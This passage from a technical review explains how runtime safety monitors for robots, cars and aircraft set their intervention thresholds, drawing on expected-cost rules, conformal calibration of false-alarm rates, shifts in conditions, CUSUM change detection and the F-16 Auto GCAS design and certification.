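The cost rule requires p to be a calibrated probability: harm should follow about 1 per cent of the moments that score 0.01. Few of the scores that robot monitors use meet this condition. A safety critic discounts future violations, so its score is lower than the probability that one will occur. Distances from the training data and disagreements between networks aren't probabilities, so comparing them with a threshold of 0.00625 would be meaningless, though they may rank situations correctly.

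*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) shows the effect of ignoring this, using models that either act on an item or send it to a person for review. A wrong action cost as much as ten reviews, so under the cost rule the models acted only when their confidence exceeded 0.9. For a model with reliable confidence, the average cost under this rule was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to data. For a model with unreliable confidence, it was 0.99, hardly better than reviewing every item. A standard rescaling of that model's confidence lowered the cost only to 0.79.

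A threshold can be fitted to recorded costs without estimating a probability, but this works badly when the more serious error is rare. When a wrong action was counted as equal to 100 reviews, a fitted threshold had an average cost of 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the cost rule's threshold. The difference may be due to chance, because it came from only a few errors: in 1,000 items, the fitted threshold allowed five wrong actions and the cost rule's threshold allowed one. But few safety datasets would contain many more serious accidents than that.

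The estimated probability has to be accurate mainly near the threshold, where the two actions have equal expected costs, as *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) explains for weather forecasts. With a threshold of 0.00625 (0.625 per cent), scoring a 30 per cent danger as 90 per cent changes no decision, while scoring a 1 per cent danger as 0.5 per cent leads the robot to continue when it should stop. But a score that is accurate at only one point ties the designer to that threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a score that is accurate across its whole range lets the user move the threshold when costs or the frequency of harm change.

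A learned score may also be least reliable once the backup policy is in control. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared its method with a safety critic and recovery policy on a simulated quadcopter. The critic's predicted risk stayed low, but half the runs failed. The paper suggests that the recovery policy led the drone into situations unlike the critic's training data. The critic had learned only from earlier data, without the further practice that the full method includes.

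### Which way estimation error moves the threshold

Motro and colleagues prove that if every estimate of p is within ε of the truth, the extra cost per decision is at most ε(M + F). For the robot, an error of 0.005 could add up to 4, nearly the cost of a stop. Estimation errors add more cost when a miss and a false alarm have very different costs. A quick method that checked only whether the cars' expected positions overlapped added 0.001 to the average cost at one second when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. When a miss cost 100, it added 1.76, about seven times the total cost of the near-perfect alarm.

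A designer who wants the lowest average cost shouldn't move the threshold just because p is uncertain, since the expected cost depends only on the average value of p. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.012. The average is 0.007, so the robot should stop, as it would if the risk were known to be 0.007. But the threshold should be lower if the estimates are usually too low, as they tend to be when a policy picks the action with the lowest score.

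A limit on the true risk is different. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can't observe everything relevant, such as an insulin controller that isn't told when the patient will eat. The system uses recent history to estimate the near-term risk ρ̂ of each possible action. It rejects actions with ρ̂ above a threshold τ and takes the best of the rest, or the least risky action if none qualifies.

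Liu and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within ε of the true risk, the true risk of the chosen action is at most τ + ε. With τ = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, the system can accept an action whose true risk is 0.30. They call this an "inflated" threshold, but the alarm still goes off at an estimate of 0.25, and only the limit on true risk rises. To keep the true risk at most 0.25, a designer would have to lower the alarm threshold to τ − ε, or 0.20. The paper says at one point that the system requires a safety margin larger than ε before it accepts an action, but the algorithm only compares the estimate with τ.

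The proof assumes that the error bound holds for all states and actions at once, with high probability, and that some action always has an estimated risk below τ. The simplest version also treats the training examples as independent, which consecutive glucose readings are not. For a single probability, the bound that Liu and colleagues use requires about 740 examples to reach ε = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. For the robot's threshold of 0.00625, it requires more than 47,000 before τ − ε exceeds zero. Sharper bounds for rare events would require fewer examples.

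Liu and colleagues set the threshold to 0.25 by hand in their experiments. They describe the score as the "likelihood or severity" of a violation, so the threshold can't be read as a 25 per cent chance of harm or used to infer a cost ratio. In the simulated adults, their system kept glucose in the target range 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for an ordinary learning agent. But glucose was dangerously low 4.2 per cent of the time with their system, compared with 2.2 per cent with the ordinary agent. Raising the threshold increased the time glucose was too low.

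*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes a filter that, unlike a safety margin, corrects an unsafe action less when its critics disagree more. With the other terms in the formula set to 1, a disagreement of 1 halves the correction, and a disagreement of 2 cuts it to a fifth. This limits how much an unreliable critic can change the machine's actions, but it permits larger violations where the danger is least certain.

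### Thresholds that change with conditions

A following distance that is adequate on an empty road may be too short in heavy traffic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts the threshold at each step:

threshold = (remaining risk budget / remaining steps) × g

The factor g is at most 1, and it falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. Before adjustment by g, the threshold for a budget of 10 over 100 steps starts at 0.1. If the car has used 8 by halfway, the threshold drops to 2/50 = 0.04. If the car has used nothing by then, the threshold rises to 10/50 = 0.2. On the last step, an untouched budget would allow a cost of 10.

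Under the expected-cost rule, a run of safe steps is no reason to raise the intervention threshold, because fifty steps without a crash don't make the next step safer or a crash less harmful. Adjusting the threshold to a risk budget makes sense when a regulator or operator has set a limit on total risk. Similarly, dense traffic should normally raise p, the estimated probability of a crash, and leave the threshold unchanged. Lowering the threshold as well is justified if the risk score doesn't account for traffic, but otherwise it counts the same danger twice.

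Tomashevskiy tested the method in four simulated driving tasks at four levels of changing conditions. The average collision rate fell from 8.22 per cent for the policy without a filter to 0.69 per cent for the same policy with one. Tomashevskiy didn't test a fixed threshold, which might have done as well, so the fall can't be credited to adjusting the threshold.

In merging traffic at the highest level of change, the filter reduced collisions only from 2.54 to 1.98 per cent. Without the filter, the rates at the four levels were 10.0, 12.31, 19.92 and 2.54 per cent, and the drop at the last level is odd. The last three rates have almost the same digits as the smallest distances reported for those levels (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41), so a copying error seems likely. Tomashevskiy acknowledges the short training, the small number of repeated runs, the crude measures of traffic and the assumption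 that a safe fallback action always exists.

Other designs adjust to recent experience. The supervisor in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts risky steps within a sliding window. Once the count reaches its limit, the next failure to find an acceptable action switches the car to a stricter filter. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts to the filter's prediction errors and becomes more cautious when safety turns out to be declining. In the long run, the share of steps on which the task policy's actions breach the safety margin stays below a chosen level. This is an average over the whole history, so the breaches could still cluster.

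### Who should choose

The people who use a machine often know the costs better than its designer. A hospital and a warehouse could run the same robot arm with different thresholds. With the method in the quadcopter study, users can start from the failure rate they will accept. If 52 per cent of flights crash without a monitor and the user wants 5 per cent, the warning system may miss at most 5/52, or 9.6 per cent, of the crashes. In the test, with misses limited to 10 per cent, the formula would have predicted a crash rate of about 5 per cent, but the actual rate was 14 per cent. The formula doesn't count crashes that happen despite a warning, which may explain the gap.

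Users aren't always the ones harmed when a system misses a hazard. A driver annoyed by false alarms might raise the warning threshold, and a pedestrian may be hurt as a result. A reasonable compromise is to let the driver adjust the threshold within limits set by someone who represents both drivers and pedestrians.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking experts for plausible bounds on the cost ratio rather than inferring it from a model's scores, which don't measure how bad an outcome is. A range is often enough to decide whether to stop. If the experts put H between 1,000 and 100,000, the robot's threshold lies between 0.00625 and 0.0000625. At p = 0.01 the robot should stop whatever the value of H in that range, so the experts' disagreement matters only when the risk is lower.

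### Harm without a price

Some people object that a death has no finite price, so a rule that needs one should not decide when a machine stops. The robot example partly supports this objection. A robot that runs for 1,000 steps at a risk of 0.006 each would cause about six injuries, yet the cost rule would never stop it, because stopping it at every step would cost 5,000 and prevent only 4,800 worth of harm.

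But if H is infinite, the threshold is zero and the monitor intervenes at any risk above zero. No moving machine is free of risk, so the robot would never work. A designer who chooses a threshold above zero implicitly assigns an injury a finite cost, H = c/(eτ), even without stating one. If a stop costs 5 and the backup prevents 80 per cent of harm, a threshold of 0.01 implies that an injury costs 625, and a threshold of 0.0001 implies 62,500.

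This reply shows that the trade-off is unavoidable, but not that anyone can determine the right price. The implied price can still reveal a bad choice. If it is 625 for a serious injury, the threshold is far too high. For a catastrophe whose probability p is near one in a million, the error in estimating p may be larger than p itself, and the cost rule then gives an exact threshold for a number nobody can measure. In that case it is better to limit where the machine may operate and how much energy it can release, since neither limit depends on estimating p.

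## How can a false-alarm rate be guaranteed from a limited number of runs?

People who can't agree on how heavily to weigh harm may still agree on a limit for one kind of error. False alarms are easier to limit than missed alarms because measuring them requires only safe runs, which most robots produce in large numbers. Suppose a hospital will accept a false alarm in one out of ten safe runs. The designer has recordings of 50 safe runs and needs a threshold that will stay within this limit on future runs.

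### Per step and per run

A monitor checks its score at every step, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each safe step has a 1 per cent chance of triggering one, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 safe steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. To keep the rate per run at 10 per cent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05 per cent.

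The steps in a real run aren't independent, since a scene that looks odd at one moment usually looks odd at the next. If the score never changed during a run, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step would also be 1 per cent per run. The same rate per step can therefore correspond to very different rates per run.

The solution is to treat each run as one observation and keep only its highest risk score. With a constant threshold, a run contains an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, regardless of how the steps in the run depend on each other.

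### Split conformal calibration

The standard method is split conformal calibration. "Split" means that the calibration runs are separate from the data that trained the monitor. The designer records n safe runs with the interventions switched off, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

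k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a target of 10 per cent, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

If a new safe run comes from the same conditions as the original 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if that score exceeds the 46th smallest of the original 50, which puts it in the top five. The chance of that is 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how accurate the monitor is.

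The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 51 runs is equally probable. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the calibration runs come from a bright morning and the new run from a dark evening, or if an engineer has removed awkward runs from the calibration set. Reusing training runs for calibration also breaks the condition, because a monitor tends to give low scores to runs it has trained on, which makes the threshold too low. In the FIPER study, Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs for training and calibration because this worked well in practice, but they note that the proof strictly requires separate sets.

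The formula also sets a minimum number of runs.

| Target false-alarm rate per run | Fewest safe runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

With 98 runs and a target of 1 per cent, the threshold would have to be the 99th-lowest score, which does not exist. The only threshold guaranteed to meet the target is an infinite one, which never raises an alarm. With 99 runs, the threshold is the highest score. The FIPER study averaged its results over ten targets from 1 to 10 per cent, but it had ten calibration runs for each real-robot task, which can support only the 10 per cent target.

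Leaving out the "+ 1" matters when runs are few. With 20 runs and a 10 per cent target, the plain 90 per cent quantile is the 18th-lowest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3/21, or 14.3 per cent. With the corrected formula, the threshold is the 19th-lowest score and the expected rate is 9.5 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from a graph of the objects in a scene, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

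### The luck of one calibration set

The 9.8 per cent is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the designer might have recorded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that its own guarantee is likewise an average and may not hold exactly for any particular calibration set. The hospital's threshold will come from only one set, and if those 50 runs were unusually calm, the threshold will be too low.

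If the 50 runs are independent and the threshold is the 46th score, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate lies between about 4 and 17 per cent, and a 43 per cent chance that it exceeds the 10 per cent target. To be at least 95 per cent sure of meeting the target, a designer has to use the 49th score instead. The false-alarm rate then averages about 4 per cent, but the monitor misses more real danger. For a target of 1 per cent, the same confidence requires 299 runs instead of 99.

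*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) divides the held-out runs in half at random 32 times, computes a threshold from one half each time, and averages the 32 thresholds. Averaging reduces the effect of an unlucky division, but it can't correct for 50 runs that were all unusually calm.

### Constant thresholds and time-varying bands

Suppose a robot's score is normally about 1 while it reaches for a cup and about 5 while it grips the cup, give or take 1. A constant threshold has to be near 6 to avoid false alarms during the grip. A score of 4 during the reach would then raise no alarm, even though it is four times the usual value.

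A time-varying band follows the normal pattern, so its threshold in this example would be about 2 during the reach and 6 during the grip. The designer divides the calibration runs into two groups and uses one to compute the average score at each moment. For each run in the other group, the designer finds the largest deviation from that average at any moment, then sorts these deviations and picks one with the conformal formula. The threshold at each moment is the average plus that deviation. Each run again contributes a single number, so the ranking argument still holds. But only half of the runs are ranked, and with 25 ranked runs the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 3.8 per cent.

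A simpler design computes a separate quantile at each time step, which limits the error at each step but gives no guarantee for a whole run. FIPER's main results use this design, which caught far more failures than the constant threshold but also raised more false alarms. The band came between the two, catching 72 per cent of failures with false alarms in 16 per cent of successful runs. The simpler design's correct alarms came earliest, on average 30 per cent of the way through the time limit, compared with 47 per cent for the band and 45 per cent for the constant threshold.

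Neither version with a guarantee met its target, which averaged 5.5 per cent. Römer and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only familiar conditions, but about 70 per cent of the test runs had altered objects or starting positions. They suspect that reusing the training runs and having few calibration runs also contributed.

A band also relies on timing. If a robot moves more slowly than usual, it may still be reaching when it would normally be gripping, so the monitor compares the score with the wrong part of the band. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a change in conditions can alter the robot's speed.

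If a monitor raises an alarm only when two scores both exceed their thresholds, false alarms can't be more frequent than with either score alone, so a 10 per cent limit on each score also limits the combination to 10 per cent. If either score is enough to raise an alarm, the combined rate could reach 20 per cent, and the designer has to calibrate each score to 5 per cent to keep the limit at 10 per cent.

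### What the guarantee leaves out

A guaranteed limit on false alarms gives no information about detection, so designers have to measure detection separately. A monitor that ignores its sensors and outputs random numbers can meet a 10 per cent limit, but it would then catch about 10 per cent of dangerous runs of the same length. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* adds that without failure data or assumptions about the new conditions, nobody can guarantee either detection or a limit on false alarms in unfamiliar runs that turn out well.

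The guarantee also applies only to the overall rate, and the rate in a particular situation can be much higher. Suppose nine in ten of the hospital's runs take place in daylight, with false alarms in 2 per cent of them, and the rest take place at night, with false alarms in 82 per cent. The overall rate is 10 per cent, but the night staff would probably switch the monitor off. The designer can calibrate a separate threshold for night runs, but this requires at least nine safe night runs for a 10 per cent target, and many more for the threshold to be reliable.

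### Limiting missed detections

The same ranking can also limit the rate of missed detections if the designer has runs that ended in harm. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) presents such a warning system, which fails to alert in less than a chosen share ε of the situations that would become unsafe without a correction.

To limit missed detections, the designer ranks the unsafe runs by their highest risk scores and sets the threshold near the bottom of the ranking. With 50 unsafe runs and a limit of 10 per cent, the threshold goes just below the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe run then has a probability of at most 5/51 (about 9.8 per cent) of staying below the threshold and being missed. Each run's highest score should come from the period in which the backup policy could still have prevented the harm, because otherwise an alarm that came too late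 would count as a detection.

Luo points out that data on unsafe situations can be very expensive to collect. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 unsafe runs. A robot that causes harm once in 1,000 runs would need about 99,000 runs to produce that many, or nearly two years of continuous operation at ten minutes a run. It would also have to cause harm 99 times, which would be unacceptable just to calibrate an alarm. Simulated or staged accidents cost less, but the guarantee then applies to real accidents only if the two kinds are exchangeable.

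Even with enough data, the two limits may conflict. If the safe runs require a threshold of at least 0.4 and the unsafe runs require one of at most 0.3, no threshold satisfies both. The designer then needs a better monitor or has to relax one of the limits.

### When conditions change

In their 2026 ensemble study, Römer and colleagues directly measured how the false-alarm rate changes outside the calibration conditions. They used 20 successful runs per task under ordinary conditions to set constant thresholds with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Then they changed one aspect of the simulated scene at a time, keeping the thresholds fixed. The table gives the share of successful runs with a false alarm for three risk scores.

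| Change | Velocity-field disagreement | Observation novelty | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a different task) | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| Object layout | 23% | 57% | 16% |
| Lighting | 34% | 71% | 32% |
| Sensor noise | 34% | 67% | 33% |
| Robot's starting position | 35% | 54% | 20% |
| Background | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| Camera position | 46% | 78% | 26% |

Without a change, the rates were close to the 10 to 14 per cent that a plain quantile of 20 runs would give. That row comes from a different task and policy, so its contrast with the other rows isn't due to the changes alone. Every rate in the rows below it exceeds the target, and most are at least double it. The novelty score did worst, as expected, because it measures how unfamiliar the scene is.

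One remedy is to include altered conditions in the calibration set. *SAFECAST* tests this with SAFE, the detector that looks for signs of failure in a policy's internal numbers. The researchers added irrelevant objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again, and used these runs to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both. On a real robot arm, they also tried cluttered backgrounds, new objects and instructions with negations. They tested the detector under stronger or different changes, including in 2,406 simulated runs for each of two policies.

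The results are F1 scores averaged over targets from 10 to 90 per cent. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Policy | Ordinary runs only | Altered runs in calibration | Altered runs in training and calibration | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
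| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Changing only the calibration set raised F1 by at most 0.04. On the real arm, most of the gain came from training the detector on altered runs. With π0, every version scored lower than raising an alarm in every run would have. At a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the π0 detector with ordinary runs had an F1 of only 0.17, so it missed most failures. A change in conditions can therefore leave a threshold too high as well as too low. Because F1 combines missed failures and false alarms, these results can't show whether the altered runs brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

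The researchers also tried more variety, with dim, bright and nearly dark scenes, red, blue and marble tabletops, and instructions in the passive voice. Pooling all of these generally gave worse results than using only the added objects and reworded instructions. A mixed calibration set guarantees the average false-alarm rate for a robot that meets the same mixture of conditions, but nobody knows that mixture in advance. *SAFECAST* acknowledges that its method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

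If the designer does know how conditions will change, weighting the calibration runs can restore the guarantee. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 50 runs were by day and 10 at night, but the robot will now work equally often at both times. The designer then counts each night run four times as much as a day run when computing the threshold. This assumes that day runs and night runs are each still like those before. The calibration set must also contain some of both, because weighting can't make up for a condition that never appears in it.

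*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these weights are hard to compute in practice for data with many dimensions, such as camera images. A run's weight is its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones, and a designer seldom knows either probability.

### When the policy keeps learning

After a learning agent updates its task policy, the policy visits different states and proposes different actions, so new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Moving the threshold also affects the data, because it changes when the backup policy takes over and therefore which states the agent sees.

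Weighting is possible in principle because the designer knows both policies and can compare the probabilities they give to each action. But a run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps. If the new policy is 5 per cent more likely to choose each action in a run of 200 steps, that run's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few calibration runs with very large weights then largely determine the result.

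Recalibrating after every update removes the need for the weights but requires a new set of runs each time. At 50 runs per calibration, 100 updates would take 5,000 runs with the interventions off, including the early ones, when the policy is least safe. Each new policy also has to act before anyone has data on it.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) fills the gap with a margin. After calibrating on runs of the current policy, it adds an allowance for the next update:

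next threshold = current threshold + M

where M limits how far the update can move the scores. If the current threshold is 0.40 and the update can raise a run's highest score by at most 0.05, a threshold of 0.45 keeps the guarantee. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes the same approach for control barrier functions and states the assumption behind it, which is that a known function of the two policies bounds the change. For a neural network acting on camera images, a useful bound of this kind would be hard to find.

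In both works the threshold is a safety margin for the controller, so a larger value makes the machine more cautious. But an alarm that sounds when the score exceeds the threshold becomes less sensitive as the threshold rises. Adding M to that threshold keeps false alarms within the limit, but the alarm misses more danger when the policy is new and its behavior is unknown.

Another approach is to alternate between updating and recalibrating until both stabilize. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the existing proof shows that this process converges if each round of changes is smaller than the previous one by a fixed proportion. The proof doesn't show that the error rate stays within its limit after each update.

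Online adjustment, which *Conformal Policy Control* traces to Gibbs and Candès (2021), needs no model of how conditions change. The monitor raises its threshold after each false alarm and lowers it slightly after each safe run without one. With a 10 per cent target, it might add 0.045 after a false alarm and subtract 0.005 after a safe run without one, so one false alarm offsets nine such runs. Over many runs, the false-alarm rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing, but the guarantee covers only this long-run average, not the next run.

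The rule also requires labels showing which alarms were false. Once the backup policy has taken over, the record usually can't show whether harm would have occurred without it. If the monitor counts every alarm without harm as false, it will raise its threshold each time an intervention prevents harm.

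## When is an intervention too early, and when is it too late?

Calibration limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, but it does not determine how early a correct alarm should come. Waiting improves the monitor's estimate because there is less of the future to predict, but it also leaves less time and space for the backup policy to work. An alarm is too late if the backup policy can no longer prevent the harm, which in the braking example happens once the remaining distance is shorter than the stopping distance. It is harder to say when an alarm is too early, because that depends on how accurate the estimate is and how much interference people will accept.

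### Better estimates, fewer options

Suppose an object will pass a robot with a gap of 2 m. The monitor predicts the gap and raises an alarm if the prediction is under 1 m. The prediction error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m for every second of lookahead. Four seconds ahead, the standard deviation is 2 m, so any prediction more than half a standard deviation too low sets off a false alarm. The table also shows how often the monitor would miss an object that was going to touch the robot (a true gap of zero).

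| Time before the object arrives | Standard deviation | False alarm, true gap 2 m | No alarm, true gap 0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2.0 m | 31% | 31% |
| 3 s | 1.5 m | 25% | 25% |
| 2 s | 1.0 m | 16% | 16% |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 2% | 2% |

If the robot needs two seconds to move out of the way, 16 per cent is the lowest false-alarm rate available with this threshold. The rate falls to 2 per cent only at one second, which leaves the robot too little time to move. Lowering the threshold to 0 m at two seconds would also cut false alarms to 2 per cent, but the monitor would then miss half the objects that were going to touch the robot.

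A faster manoeuvre would reduce both errors. If the robot could get clear in one second, the intervention could wait until the time in the last row of the table. A sensor whose error grew half as fast would give the same error rates at two seconds. In this example, an engineer can therefore gain as much by improving the backup policy as by improving the prediction.

These figures assume a single check. If the monitor checked at four, three and two seconds and acted on the first alarm, it would stop for the harmless object 57 per cent of the time and miss only about 1 per cent of the objects on course to touch the robot, assuming independent errors. Successive predictions usually share some of their error, so in practice the extra checks would add fewer false stops and prevent fewer misses. A designer can keep some of the benefit of early checks by making the threshold stricter for earlier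 checks, so that only a very clear danger triggers an early alarm.

### The value of waiting

The expected-cost rule leaves out a third choice, waiting to decide later, which may be better than either acting now or never acting.

In the robot example, a stop costs 5, an injury costs 1,000 and the backup prevents 80 per cent of injuries. Under the rule, the robot should stop at an estimated risk of 0.01, and the average cost of stopping is 7.

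Now suppose a clearer reading will arrive in two seconds. Nine times in ten, it will lower the estimated risk to 0.001, and the robot can carry on at an expected cost of 1. Otherwise, it will raise the estimate to 0.091, and the robot will stop at an expected cost of 23.2. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 23.2 = 3.22, less than half the cost of stopping now.

That calculation assumes that the backup will work as well in two seconds as it does now. If it would prevent only 30 per cent of injuries by then, waiting would cost 7.77 and the robot should stop at once. Waiting is the better choice as long as the later stop would still prevent at least about 38 per cent. A risk above the threshold is therefore not enough to justify an immediate intervention, because the monitor also has to estimate how quickly the available interventions are becoming less effective.

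### Detecting a change from noisy readings

Some dangers start unpredictably. When a gripper begins to slip, for example, the monitor has to detect the change in a noisy signal. Waiting for more readings makes detection more reliable but lets the slip continue.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each reading, the monitor updates a running total:

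S = max(0, previous S + log L)

Here L is the likelihood ratio, which is the reading's likelihood after the change divided by its likelihood before the change. Normal readings usually make log L negative, so without the floor at zero, S would keep falling during a long quiet period and a later alarm would be delayed. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the readings average 0 before the change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. Then log L is the reading minus 0.5. The total starts at 0, and readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 take it to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. None of those readings would be remarkable alone, but together they begin to suggest a change.

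The average time between false alarms is at least e^h checks. The table gives this minimum and the approximate delay for a monitor that checks ten times a second.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms, at least | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 10 seconds | 1.0 s |
| 6.9 | 100 seconds | 1.4 s |
| 9.2 | 17 minutes | 1.9 s |
| 13.8 | 28 hours | 2.8 s |

Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed time between false alarms adds only about half a second to the average detection delay. If harm follows four seconds after the slip begins and the robot needs two seconds to respond, the alarm must come within two seconds. The third row's average delay of 1.9 seconds just meets that limit, but many individual alarms would still come too late.

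In 1986 George Moustakides proved that no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the designer knows how the readings are distributed before and after the change, and that the readings are independent. Robot monitors seldom meet either condition. FIPER's sum over recent steps accepts a longer delay in exchange for fewer false alarms, much as CUSUM does, but it has no proof of optimality.

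### The F-16's margin of a second and a half

Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, has to act late enough that conscious pilots don't object. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists its three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

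Ranking collision avoidance last among Auto GCAS's priorities can make sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it protects nobody while it is off. A system that prevents 98 per cent of crashes while it is on, but is off for half of all flying, prevents 49 per cent overall, compared with 90 per cent for a less protective system that stays on. Under these assumptions, giving up some protection to avoid interfering with pilots saves more lives.

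To find out what pilots would accept, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the developers could identify recoveries that had started earlier or later than intended. The developers measured the time between the pull-up and the last moment when the aircraft's best recovery would still clear the ground, an interval that Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance budget". The programme's criterion was about 1.5 seconds, so an automatic recovery that begins with less than that to spare should not seem premature.

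Earlier systems used height above the ground, but time works better because the same height can leave very different margins. The jet in the 2016 incident lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, so it covered at least 1,350 feet in an average 1.5 seconds of the fall. An aircraft descending at 50 feet per second covers 75 feet in that time. A height limit suitable for the jet would cause constant false alarms in the slower aircraft.

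According to Lyons and colleagues, pilots accept a recovery if it is timely and aggressive. Auto GCAS pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), as pilots learn to do. A hard pull-up also takes less time, so the system can wait longer before deciding, like the robot with the faster manoeuvre.

Warnings alone had not solved the problem because they were prone to false alarms and relied on the pilot to respond, which an unconscious or disoriented pilot may be unable to do correctly. By 2022 the US Air Force had credited the automatic system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are unusually convincing because a jet diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But a count of saves doesn't show how many other recoveries were unnecessary.

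### Losing and keeping trust

In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to the pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Pilots accepted the system much more readily once they worried less about interference. The study was qualitative and involved only test pilots, so it can't show how many false recoveries an ordinary squadron would tolerate before turning the system off.

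Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on without extra checks while it is silent). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed detections mainly reduce reliance, although either error can affect both. An automatic recovery needs no compliance from the pilot, so pilots show distrust by overriding the system or turning it off.

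Too much trust is also dangerous. Auto GCAS displays two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so that the pilot isn't surprised. Test pilots liked this, but Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could also help a pilot fly closer to the ground on purpose. The system is designed for pilots who fly as they did before they had it. A pilot who treats the last safe moment as a normal operating limit uses up the margin meant for errors in the terrain map or the aircraft model.

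### Acceptable error rates for small aircraft

Small private aircraft also crash into terrain while under control, but they can't pull up as sharply as a fighter. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. At 60 metres per second in a 10-degree descent, levelling off takes about 1.1 seconds at 2 g and 0.3 seconds at 5 g, ignoring the time the aircraft takes to respond. The gentler recovery has to begin earlier, when the prediction of a crash is less certain.

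*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to certify such systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. The paper's early flight data suggest that a small aircraft may need less force than engineers had expected if the system can choose among several escape paths, since turning away from a hill may take less force than climbing over it.

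LeClair and colleagues propose separate limits for three kinds of unwanted outcome.

| Outcome | Meaning | Severity | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed but acts too early or without need | Minor | 1 in 1,000 in cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; up to 1 in 10 at the lowest permitted clearance |
| Erroneous activation | A fault, such as an error in the terrain map, triggers the system | Major, or hazardous if it creates a risk of collision | If it creates such a risk: 1 in 10,000 near airports, 1 in 100,000 en route |
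| Unresolved collision | The system tries to avoid the terrain but fails | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 |

LeClair and colleagues adapt the last limit from a requirement for airliner systems, where it sets how often the equipment may fail to perform its function. A crash would require the equipment to fail when the aircraft was also heading for terrain. The limit can't be an acceptable rate of crashes, because it is about 100 times the FAA's baseline for all fatal accidents in private and other general aviation, which was 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours.

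At the nuisance limit of one unnecessary activation per 1,000 hours, there would be about 100 for each fatal accident prevented, even if every fatal accident were a preventable collision with terrain. But a pilot who flies 100 hours a year would average only one every ten years. The roadmap doesn't test whether pilots would trust the system enough to accept that rate.

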